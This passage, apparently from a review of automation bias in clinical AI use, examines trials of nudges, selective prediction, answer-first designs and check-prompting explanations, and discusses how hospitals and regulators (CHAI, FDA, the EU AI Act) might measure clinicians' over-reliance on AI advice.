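Training in AI literacy didn't fully protect the physicians in Qazi's first trial. Qazi and colleagues then tried changing what physicians see beside the advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026, 72 AI-trained physicians evaluated six vignettes with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into three of the recommendations. All the physicians could choose whether to consult the recommendations, and half of the physicians, chosen at random, also saw a nudge, a cue that steers people without restricting their choices.

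The nudge had two parts. One was a figure for ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets, and the other was a numeric rating and a coloured light for the case at hand. The trial's registration explains how the light worked. Three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro Thinking and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average determined the colour:

- Red meant that the average was below ChatGPT's accuracy on the standard datasets.
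- Orange meant that it was above that accuracy but below 100%.
- Green meant that it was 100%. Even then, the usual AI safety warnings stayed on the screen.

Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than those without it (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the first trial, planted errors lowered scores by 14 points, so the nudge may have prevented much of the harm. However, the two trials used different physicians and versions of ChatGPT, and the interval includes gains too small to matter.

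The trial's abstract reports only the average over all six vignettes, which is a serious gap in the evidence for a remedy. The next table shows three invented sets of results that would each produce the 7.6-point average, and what each would mean for an AI that is wrong one time in ten.

| Change with wrong advice (invented) | Change with right advice (invented) | Average in the trial | Average if 10% of advice is wrong |
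|---|---|---|---|
| +15.2 points | 0 | +7.6 points | +1.5 points |
| +7.6 points | +7.6 points | +7.6 points | +7.6 points |
| +20.2 points | −5.0 points | +7.6 points | −2.5 points |

In the last row, the nudge would make physicians perform worse in practice. The middle row is also possible, because an orange or green light could persuade a doubtful physician to accept good advice. The researchers also registered a plan to compare the nudge's effect across the signals, which would approximate the missing split if the colours tracked the planted errors well.

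Both groups had ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether physicians with the nudge did better than they would have without AI. It also tested the two parts of the nudge together, and the accuracy figure may not have helped, since a high figure could have made physicians trust ChatGPT more. A trial with four groups (neither part, only the figure, only the light, and both) would separate their effects. Everyone finished in one session of about 75 minutes, which is too short to find out whether physicians stop noticing the light over time.

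### Where a reliable signal would come from

The light could be much less accurate on a ward than in the trial. The researchers wrote the planted errors themselves, and an LLM that would have given the original answer has a good chance of detecting the change. In real use, the errors would be ChatGPT's own, so one of the three raters, GPT-5.1, would be rating its own mistake, and the other two might make the same one. This is the same problem of correlated errors that arises between a clinician and an AI.

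Suppose a warning light comes on for 10% of correct advice. In the trial it also comes on for 90% of wrong advice, but on the ward it might come on for only half of the AI's natural errors.

| Invented example | Half the advice wrong, 90% of errors flagged | One in ten wrong, 90% flagged | One in ten wrong, 50% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of flagged advice that is wrong | 90% | 50% | 36% |
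| Share of unflagged advice that is wrong | 10% | 1% | 6% |

Even if the light works as well on the ward as it did in the trial, half of its warnings will be false alarms, and clinicians may learn to ignore the light. If it catches only half the errors, clinicians will get no warning about the other half and may check those cases less carefully than they would have without the light.

The colour rule also has weaknesses. If two LLMs are 100% confident and the third is 70% confident, the average is 90%. With a benchmark accuracy of 85%, the light is orange and the average hides the third model's doubt. The same ratings produce a red light if the benchmark accuracy is 95%.

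A hospital should test an AI tool's colour-coded confidence ratings on its own past cases before showing them to clinicians. Of the recommendations rated about 90%, roughly nine in ten should turn out to be right. If only seven in ten are, the screen should show 70%.

Clinicians can also misread an accurate confidence signal. Trip Database (2026) describes feedback on AskTrip, its tool for answering clinical questions, which had marked a cautious answer in green. The green meant confidence in the answer, but at first it looked like support for the treatment. A clinician scanning quickly could take "we are confident that this drug does little" as a recommendation to prescribe it. Trip Database is considering a neutral colour or a clearer label. A trial could easily compare these by asking participants afterwards what they thought the colour meant.

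### Hiding doubtful advice

If clinicians follow doubtful advice despite a warning, designers can have the AI withhold that advice and give its answer only on other cases. This is called selective prediction, or suppression. A 2023 study of knee scans was a forerunner. It is one of several simulations that *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) cites as earlier work.

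In the knee study, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals read 200 MRI scans for a torn anterior cruciate ligament, once with AI and once without, 14 days apart. The AI was wrong in about 9% of cases. The clinicians' accuracy rose from 87.2% without AI to 96.4% with it. The published percentages imply a helpful switch rate of about 97% and a harmful switch rate of about 24%. So the clinicians accepted nearly all the corrections they needed but gave up about a quarter of the right answers that the AI contradicted.

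They did this even though the screen displayed the AI's confidence with an indicator colour. The researchers had calculated the confidence from the AI's accuracy on 2,273 earlier scans and had warned the clinicians not to rely on low-confidence advice. Harmful switches were still most common where the displayed confidence was only 25%. Nobody read the scans with AI but without the colour, so the colour may have prevented some errors, but it didn't prevent all of them. In interviews afterwards, the clinicians denied that the AI had misled them, which is a good reason not to judge a remedy by asking its users whether it worked.

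The researchers then identified the range of AI output in which the advice was more likely to mislead clinicians than to correct them. Sixteen of the 200 scans fell in this range. To estimate the effect of withholding the advice on those scans, they replaced each clinician's answer with the one that clinician had given without AI.

| Knee scans, 8,000 readings with AI | All advice shown | Advice hidden on 16 scans (simulated) |
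|---|---|---|
| Harmful switches | 132 | 77 |
| Helpful switches | 833 | 806 |
| All errors | 290 | 265 |

The paper reports this as 41.7% fewer harmful switches and only 3.2% fewer helpful ones. The strategy prevents harmful switches in 55 readings and helpful ones in 27. This is a net gain, but accuracy rises only from 96.4% to 96.7%. The true gain may be smaller, because the researchers chose the range using the same readings they used to estimate its benefit.

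The simulation also assumes that a clinician who knows the AI has withheld its advice behaves as if there were no AI. Jabbour and colleagues tested that assumption.

### How silence can mislead

Jabbour and colleagues asked 259 clinicians from nine US states to treat patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, any combination of these, or none. Clinicians decided separately on antibiotics, diuretics and steroids, the standard treatments for the three conditions. They treated three cases without AI and then six with it. In the AI cases, 125 randomly chosen clinicians saw every prediction. For the other 134, the software hid the wrong predictions and displayed "the model defers to you" instead.

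The results cover only the conditions for which the software would hide the prediction.

| Treatment decisions | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatment missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatment given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the wrong predictions brought unneeded treatment back to its usual level, but clinicians missed needed treatments about as often as when they saw those predictions. The paper's title says that selective prediction "increases false negatives", which is true only in comparison with clinicians working without AI. A hospital that already shows every prediction would therefore probably gain from withholding the wrong ones, but a hospital without AI would miss more needed treatments in these cases if it introduced selective prediction.

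Suppose a patient has both heart failure and pneumonia. The screen shows a high score for heart failure, a low score for chronic lung disease, and only a notice that the model defers on pneumonia. A clinician who sees one likely cause may treat the heart failure without investigating the pneumonia. Without AI, she would have had to consider all three causes herself.

Jabbour and colleagues suggest this happens either because clinicians read the missing prediction as a sign that the condition is absent, or because the displayed conditions come to mind more easily. The first would be an understandable habit, because most warning software shows no alert when it finds nothing wrong. Before continuing, clinicians in this group had to confirm that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition", so one sentence of instruction isn't enough to break the habit.

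Experience with decision support may help. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used it in practice and by 2 points among those who had. But the experienced users were also older and more likely to be physicians, and the researchers treat this comparison as exploratory.

The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could have contributed to the later errors. The paper compares each AI condition with the cases without AI but does not directly test the difference between 50% and 55%, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

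The study also tested selective prediction under favorable conditions, because the software used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. It withheld every wrong prediction and a few correct ones, which made up about 11% of those withheld. A real system wouldn't have the diagnoses, so it would show some confident errors and withhold more correct predictions. These results barely reflect the effect of losing that correct advice. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) explores using a second model to choose which predictions to withhold, partly because an AI can be less accurate for some groups of patients. The second model would need to be checked in the same way as a confidence signal, separately for each of those groups.

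Designers could try to make it harder for clinicians to misread the absence of advice from the model. The screen could show "pneumonia not assessed" instead of "the model defers to you", and require the clinician to record her own judgement before continuing. These changes would need to be tested in a trial, given how little the confirmation step achieved.

### Asking the clinician to answer first

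Another remedy is to withhold all advice until the clinician has committed to an answer. The radiologists in Fogliato's experiment who answered first agreed less with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested the order of advice and answer with an LLM and 70 US physicians, nearly all of them in internal medicine.

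The researchers instructed GPT-4 to act as a discussion partner. In one group, 27 physicians saw its diagnoses and its suggested next steps before they answered. In the other, 43 physicians answered first and then pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The system could also compare its diagnoses with the physician's, criticise each one and discuss the case.

| Condition | Average score |
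|---|---|
| Physicians before seeing AI advice | 75% |
| Physicians who answered first, after AI advice | 82% |
| Physicians who saw AI advice first | 85% |

The three-point difference in score between physicians who saw the AI advice first and those who answered first could be due to chance (95% interval −1.7 to 7.6). Physicians who saw the advice first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the score that most affect patients. These results don't show that answering first protects patients, and it may lead physicians to make less use of good advice.

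But the trial didn't test for automation bias. The researchers planted no errors, and the AI alone scored about as well as the assisted physicians or better. When advice is nearly always good, anything that makes physicians follow it more closely will raise their scores. If seeing the advice first did cause harm, the harm would appear mainly in the rare cases where the advice was wrong.

The group that answered before seeing the AI's advice provides some information about harm. After the advice, their score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. The gains totalled 102 points, far more than the 13 points lost. Some of the gain may have come from looking at the case a second time, but this effect can't be separated from the AI's because no group revised its answers without AI.

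Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design for most of the improvement, because physicians in the earlier GPT-4 trial by Goh and colleagues gained only two points from the ordinary chatbot on the same vignettes. But physicians were not randomised between the two trials. First-time users of generative AI made up 32% of participants in the earlier trial and 8% in the new one, where a facilitator also showed everyone how to paste in the whole case. These differences alone could explain a good part of the larger gain.

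The AI, too, was influenced by seeing the other's diagnoses first. In matched samples of 29 cases, its list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had answered first, and 3% when the AI had. The researchers had told it to analyse the case independently, but it didn't always do so. A physician with a wrong diagnosis may therefore become more certain of it when the AI repeats it as an apparently independent second opinion.

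This could also explain why answering first brought a smaller gain on the final diagnosis and next steps. The obvious fix is to run the AI's analysis before it receives the physician's answer and show it to her only after she has recorded that answer, which would keep both opinions independent. A trial of this version should include deliberate errors in the AI's advice and add a group of physicians who review their cases a second time without AI.

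Answering first took little extra time. Cases took an average of 688 seconds in that group and 631 in the other, and the 57-second difference could be due to chance. Without the six physicians who didn't follow the instructions, the difference was 92 seconds. Even one extra minute per patient is a lot in a ten-minute appointment, though it may be reasonable for a difficult diagnosis in hospital.

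### Explanations that prompt checking

Ordinary explanations of AI advice are a poor remedy for automation bias. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experiments (11 in healthcare) with 19,774 participants and concluded that explanations often make a system more acceptable without improving decisions or reducing the bias. In one of the studies, heat maps improved radiologists' accuracy when the AI was right but encouraged overdiagnosis when it was wrong. Other researchers found that complex explanations overloaded people and that very simple ones made them more vulnerable to wrong advice. Offering several types of explanation didn't help people detect errors either.

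Romeo and Conti recommend explanations that make people check the advice themselves. For the blood thinner in the earlier example, an ordinary explanation might be "full dose, because the patient has atrial fibrillation". One that prompts checking might be "full dose, if kidney function is still normal; the last result is three weeks old, so look for a newer one". The second gives the doctor a specific check to make, and its result could change her decision.

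The support for this recommendation is indirect, coming mainly from experiments that changed how people received advice rather than from trials of such explanations in clinics. Buçinca and colleagues tested three "cognitive forcing" designs, in which people had to request the AI's suggestion, wait for it, or make their own decision first. These designs interrupt the habit of accepting an answer as soon as it appears. Compared with simple explanations, they reduced reliance on wrong advice, and people performed about equally well when the advice was right. A remedy needs both results, but participants disliked the designs and preferred the ones that demanded less effort.

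In another experiment in the review, participants used an AI dashboard to choose job applicants. Those who checked the recommendations more thoroughly made better decisions. Telling participants that the AI could make mistakes led to more checking, but stressing that they were responsible for the decision made no clear difference. If clinicians respond in the same way, a message such as "you are the final decision-maker" would do little for patients.

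Clinicians also need time to check the AI's advice. In another experiment, people with less time for the final decision moved closer to the AI's answer, while having longer to look beforehand made them trust their own judgement more. A prompt that works in a laboratory may fail in an emergency department if clinicians there have too little time to follow it.

An AI asked to tell clinicians what to check may direct them to the wrong place if it doesn't detect its own mistake. A doctor prompted to look up the kidney result, for example, might overlook an incorrect weight, which also affects the dose. A trial should therefore put half the planted errors where the prompt directs attention and half elsewhere, to show whether clinicians catch more errors in the first group only by missing more in the second.

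Romeo and Conti's review is a useful source of ideas for reducing the bias, but it can't be used to rank them because it excluded preprints and conference papers, combined very different tasks, and added some studies from the researchers' own files to those found in database searches.

### Choosing between the remedies

| Remedy | Evidence on wrong advice | Cost in time | Main side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
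| Accuracy figure and coloured signal | 7.6-point gain among 72 physicians, averaged over right and wrong advice | Probably a few seconds | False alarms, and too much trust in advice without a warning |
| Hiding doubtful advice | 55% of treatment decisions right instead of 50%, among 259 clinicians | Clinicians must decide the hidden items alone | More missed treatments than without AI |
| Answering first | Less agreement with wrong advice in Fogliato's small study; no planted errors in Everett's trial | About a minute per case, though this could be chance | Loss of good advice, and an AI that repeats the clinician's errors |
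| Prompts and forced checks | Better results with wrong advice in Buçinca's experiment | High, because extra effort is the purpose | Users dislike them and may avoid them |

The most informative trial tested hiding doubtful advice, but this remedy is a poor choice where a missed disease is the main danger. A coloured signal is the easiest remedy to add to existing software, and is reasonable to try if the hospital can show that the colours match the AI's real errors. Forced checks make the most sense for a few high-risk decisions, such as the dose of a blood thinner, because clinicians are unlikely to tolerate them for every patient.

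None of these remedies has yet passed the full test, partly because showing that a remedy is safe takes more clinicians than showing that it works. As in the comparison of AI with a colleague, about 55 clinicians per group would be enough to detect a fall in the harmful switch rate from 23% to 15%. But with the 90% AI, a fall of 3.6 points in the helpful switch rate would cancel the benefit. Ruling out a fall that large would take more than 400 clinicians per group, even if the remedy did not lower the helpful switch rate.

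A much smaller trial can still detect a bad remedy. Remedy A in the first table lowers the helpful switch rate from 60% to 40%. Under the same assumptions, about 14 clinicians per group would usually be enough to detect that drop.

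## Measuring automation bias in daily clinical use

A hospital can't use a harmful switch rate from a simulation to tell how often wrong AI advice misleads clinicians on its wards. To calculate its own rate, it would need to know the right answer for each patient and what the clinician thought before seeing the advice, but ordinary records rarely contain either.

The correct answer may not become clear for months, if ever. If a doctor accepts the AI's diagnosis of a viral infection and the patient recovers, nobody finds out whether the infection was bacterial. Clinicians' initial answers are also missing because they usually record only their final decision, often with the AI output already on the screen.

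Wrong advice is also much rarer in daily use than in a test with planted errors. Suppose an AI is wrong 2% of the time and clinicians working alone are right 80% of the time (both figures are invented). A hospital would need 25,000 cases to collect 400 in which the clinician started with the right answer and the advice was wrong.

Clinicians may become less watchful when a tool rarely fails, an effect that AHRQ calls a "vigilance decrement". But they may take more care with real patients than with invented ones, so it is hard to predict whether the rate of automation bias will be higher on a ward or in a test.

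### Why acceptance rates mislead

Software can easily count how often clinicians accept its advice, but a high acceptance rate is not evidence of automation bias, because clinicians should accept most of the advice from a good tool. In the next example, two wards each receive 1,000 recommendations from a tool that is right 95% of the time.

| Invented example | Ward A | Ward B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 940 of 950 | 905 of 950 |
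| Wrong advice accepted | 10 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| All advice accepted | 95% | 95% |
| Share of wrong advice accepted | 20% | 90% |

Ward B accepts nearly all the wrong advice and rejects more of the right advice than the other ward does. Judged by acceptance rate alone, both wards look ideal because both rates match the tool's accuracy.

Changes in the override rate over time are more useful than a single measurement. Dinc and Ardic, in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, suggest monitoring how often clinicians override an AI agent, along with abnormal patterns in the agent's actions. If overrides fall from 12% to 4% within a month, the tool may have improved or clinicians may have stopped checking it. Somebody has to review individual cases to find out which.

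### Checking advice against outcomes

The most direct method is an audit, in which reviewers compare a sample of accepted and rejected advice with what later turned out to be true. Rejected advice is usually scarce, so reviewers should sample it more heavily and weight the results to match how often clinicians accept and reject advice in practice.

| Invented audit | Accepted advice | Rejected advice |
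|---|---|---|
| Recommendations in a year | 9,500 | 500 |
| Reviewed | 300 | 300 |
| Found to be wrong | 9 (3%) | 180 (60%) |
| Estimated number wrong in the whole year | 285 | 300 |

Clinicians in this example accepted about 49% of the wrong advice (285 out of 585). An auditor who forgot to scale up the sample counts would get 5% (9 out of 189) and conclude that the problem was small. The 49% estimate is still imprecise because it depends on only nine errors in the accepted sample. Allowing for chance in that sample alone, the true figure could be from about 33% to 64%. Reviewing more of the accepted advice would narrow this range.

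Some of the clinicians in the 49% would have been wrong without the AI, so this figure is not a harmful switch rate. Reviewers can measure automation bias more closely by asking whether the clinician could reasonably have found evidence in the chart against the advice. They should judge this from the chart as it stood at the time, before they learn the outcome, because errors look much more obvious in hindsight.

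Audits also tend to find false alarms more easily than missed disease. If an AI wrongly flags a mammogram and the radiologist agrees, a biopsy will probably expose the error within weeks. A cancer that both missed may not appear for a year, or may appear at another hospital. An audit that includes only patients with a confirmed diagnosis will therefore miss many omission errors. Hospitals can find more of these errors by following a random sample of cleared patients for longer or asking specialists to reread their scans without AI.

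Some outcomes can't show whether the clinician made the right decision. A patient who recovers after unnecessary antibiotics looks the same in the record as one who needed them.

### Time spent and sources opened

Software can record how long a clinician keeps the advice on screen and whether she opens the test results or references behind it. These logs are available for every patient soon after the decision, but they measure checking rather than error. An experienced doctor may confirm a correct dose in five seconds, and another may read for two minutes and still accept a wrong one.

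The logs are most informative when the clinician could not have done the necessary check. If a kidney result is available only on a separate screen and the doctor accepts a blood thinner dose without opening that screen, she probably didn't check the result. She could still have heard it on the ward round, so someone should ask her before treating the log as proof of bias.

The logs and an audit are more useful together. The audit identifies wrong advice that clinicians accepted, and the logs help to distinguish the weak form of automation bias from the strong form, which may need a different remedy.

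Hospitals should be careful about using review times to judge individual clinicians, because a doctor who knows that her manager tracks her review times can leave the page open while she does something else.

### First answers for a sample of cases

To calculate a harmful switch rate in live care, the hospital needs some provisional diagnoses that clinicians make before they see the advice. The software could ask for one in a random 5% of cases. It should skip emergencies, where even a short delay could harm the patient.

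In an invented example with 20,000 cases a year, this would give 1,000 first answers. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases and clinicians working alone are right in 80%, only about 40 of the 1,000 cases will have a correct first answer and wrong advice. Nine harmful switches among those 40 would give a rate of 22.5%, with a simple 95% interval of about 12% to 38%. This interval is narrow enough to reveal a serious problem but too wide to detect a modest change from one year to the next.

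The hospital would also have to establish the right answer in all 1,000 cases, or at least in those where the clinician and the AI disagreed at first. If it checked only the disagreements, it would miss the errors they shared, but those don't count towards either switch rate.

Fogliato's experiment with veterinary radiologists suggests that asking clinicians for an answer before they see the AI's advice can also change their final decision. Since the software chooses at random which cases to ask about, the hospital can measure this effect by comparing how often clinicians accept wrong advice in those cases and in the rest.

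### Planted errors in simulation and in live care

A simulation avoids most of these problems. Clinicians can use the hospital's own software on invented patients in a training copy of the record system, with enough errors planted in its advice to measure a harmful switch rate. Repeating the simulation after each major software update would show whether clinicians' responses had changed. But the clinicians know that nobody will be hurt, and they may not have the interruptions of a normal shift, so the hospital still needs to audit real cases.

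Planting errors in the advice for real patients would give more realistic results, but it would be very hard to justify. If a hospital planted 100 errors and its clinicians had the 80% accuracy and 23% harmful switch rate of the earlier example, about 18 patients would get a wrong decision because of the test.

A pharmacist or second doctor could catch the error before treatment, but they may also trust the AI or assume that the first doctor has already checked its advice. The false advice could also remain in the record, where other clinicians and AI tools might later use it.

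Even with consent, patients would take on a risk with no benefit to themselves, and clinicians who knew that the hospital planted errors might start rejecting good advice. Secret testing would avoid that reaction until somebody found out, but the discovery could damage trust in both the software and the hospital.

Adding an invented patient to the real work queue is less dangerous, but it takes time from real patients, and an order for the invented patient could reach the pharmacy or laboratory. For most hospitals, simulation is the better place to plant errors.

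### Clinical notes in the PreA trial

Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of automation bias in live care without planting any errors. Their large trial, reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested PreA, a chatbot that interviews patients on their phones before they see a specialist. PreA then writes the specialist a report with the patient's history, suggested tests, treatment recommendations and one to three possible diagnoses.

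The trial's analysis included 2,069 patients of 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. A computer assigned patients to use PreA alone, use it with staff help, or go without it. Specialists received a report containing only age and sex for patients without PreA. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who used PreA alone and 4.41 minutes for those without it.

Specialists spent an average of 15 seconds on each PreA report. That is very little time to weigh several diagnoses and the evidence for them, so there was a real possibility that they would adopt the chatbot's conclusions.

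Tao and colleagues randomly sampled 576 clinical notes from patients who had used PreA and 300 from patients who had not. They trained a computer program, called a classifier, on two thirds of the notes to recognise which group a note came from, then tested it on the rest. If PreA had changed the notes in a consistent way, the classifier should have done better than guessing.

It did not. Its F1 score, which combines how many of the notes it labelled as PreA notes really were (precision) with how many of the PreA notes it found (recall), was 0.57 (P = 0.81). Tossing a coin for each note would give the same score. About 66% of the notes came from PreA patients, so a coin would have a precision of 0.66 and a recall of 0.50:

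F1 = 2 × 0.66 × 0.50 / (0.66 + 0.50) = 0.57

Tao and colleagues call this "compelling evidence against the direct adoption of LLM-generated content". It is reasonable evidence that specialists weren't pasting chatbot text into their notes, since copied text would probably have had a recognisable style. But the trial had specialists read the report on the patient's phone, which already discouraged copying.

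The classifier could not detect when a specialist read a wrong diagnosis, believed it and wrote it down in her own words. A note that wrongly diagnoses asthma can look just like a correct one. Telling them apart requires knowing what was wrong with the patient, and the analysis didn't compare the notes with confirmed diagnoses.

Harmful switches would also have been too rare to affect the result. Suppose PreA was wrong for 10% of patients, and the specialists had the same invented 80% accuracy and 23% harmful switch rate as before. About 11 of the 576 PreA notes would then contain a harmful switch, and only three or four of those would be in the test set.

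The classifier could have missed even a broader influence on decisions. It learned from only about 584 notes across 24 medical disciplines, and notes from a skin clinic and a heart clinic differ far more than PreA is likely to change either. The same specialists also treated patients with and without PreA, so anything they learned from its reports could have affected both sets of notes.

Tao and colleagues also compared the numbers of diagnoses, tests and treatments in the notes and found no significant differences. But the number of diagnoses stays the same if a wrong one replaces a right one.

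The trial also compared PreA's reports with specialists' notes, which is more relevant to automation bias. The diagnoses substantially agreed in 66.7% of cases. Open disagreement was rare, at 2.8% to 5.7% across history, diagnosis and test orders, and specialists left the entry blank in the remaining cases. When specialists did write a diagnosis, it therefore agreed with PreA's at least 92% of the time.

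This acceptance rate could mean that PreA was nearly always right or that specialists tended to follow it. Acceptance rates can't distinguish between the two. Of the 72 specialists who rated PreA useful for their decisions, 63 named its diagnostic suggestions as one of its most valuable features.

A modified trial could measure PreA's influence. Every patient would use the chatbot, but a random half of PreA's reports would be hidden from specialists until after the consultation. If specialists' diagnoses matched 80% of the hidden reports and 92% of the visible ones (invented figures), the difference would be due to seeing the report. Independent experts could then establish the right diagnoses and, in cases where PreA was wrong, compare specialists' error rates with and without the report. A hospital introducing a tool gradually could use the same method, since some of its clinicians will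 have to wait for the tool anyway.

### What institutions ask for

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a US group that includes health systems and technology companies, does recommend measuring clinicians' over-reliance. CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* for agentic AI lists dozens of measures, including one called "Automation Bias / Overreliance". It covers how far users accept an agent's output without appropriate scrutiny, and gives three examples of what to record:

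- how often users override incorrect outputs
- how long they take to review outputs
- how often they accept errors planted in an evaluation.

CHAI assigns this measure to the organisation that uses the agent, after deployment, and sets no benchmark. That is sensible, because the results depend heavily on the cases and on how often the AI is wrong. But CHAI also gives no formula, so two hospitals could report very different things under the same name.

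The first and third examples, like the harmful switch rate, need a matching measure for correct outputs, so hospitals should also report how often clinicians accept correct advice.

CHAI also recommends separating human interventions into those that policy requires, those prompted by uncertainty or safety concerns, and those that rescue a failed task. Otherwise, an auditor could count a routine sign-off as an override. The framework also includes a measure of how many sessions have a complete record of the agent's tool calls, outputs and timestamps. An auditor needs that record to find out which kidney result the agent used, though it won't show whether the doctor looked at that result.

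CHAI is unusual in including human behaviour. A review it cites found that 83% of evaluations of agentic AI used technical measures, but only 30% used human-centred ones.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses automation bias in deciding which software it regulates as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains when advice software for health professionals falls outside that category. FDA (2026) issued the current version on 29 January, replacing one from 6 January. To be exempt, software must meet four criteria:

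1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as an electrocardiogram.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

AI that reads mammograms or brain scans fails the first criterion and remains a device. An LLM that suggests diagnoses from written symptoms and laboratory results could meet all four criteria.

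The fourth criterion is most closely connected to automation bias. FDA recommends that developers describe the data and methods behind the advice, report how well it performed in clinical studies, and alert the clinician to missing or unexpected patient information. An alert that the software has no recent kidney result, for example, could help the doctor choosing a blood thinner dose.

FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet this criterion, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the advice. For example, FDA does not intend to enforce device rules for software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from ordinary clinical data, but it still oversees similar software that predicts an event in the next 24 hours. FDA also states that automation bias increases in urgent situations, although the experimental evidence on time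 pressure is mixed.

The rules have loosened somewhat since 2022. Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026?* (2026), a legal summary of the 6 January version, reports that developers now need only summarize their general approach, as long as the intended user can understand the basis of the advice. FDA also decided not to enforce device rules for otherwise exempt software that offers a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate.

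The fourth criterion's weakness is that it concerns whether clinicians can review the advice, and people often don't use the information they have. Ding's participants checked citations on fewer than one in ten of the answers that had them. FDA notes that developers may sometimes need usability testing to show that they meet the criterion, but its guidance, which is not legally binding, does not call for measuring the harmful switch rate. A good usability test would include both right and wrong advice, with and without the supporting information. If that information doesn't help clinicians tell right advice from wrong, it does little to help them review it.

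FDA may ask for more from makers of generative AI, including LLMs. In August, FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper seeking views on how to evaluate generative AI devices before they reach the market and monitor them afterwards. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency plans to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year.

Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 14 will require developers to supply those systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them understand their limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on them, which the Act calls automation bias, and override their output. As passed in 2024, the Act counts AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an independent assessment before sale. Article 14 does not require anyone to measure whether overseers reject wrong advice.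 Awareness is a poor substitute for that measurement, since planted errors lowered the scores of even the AI-trained physicians in Qazi's trial.
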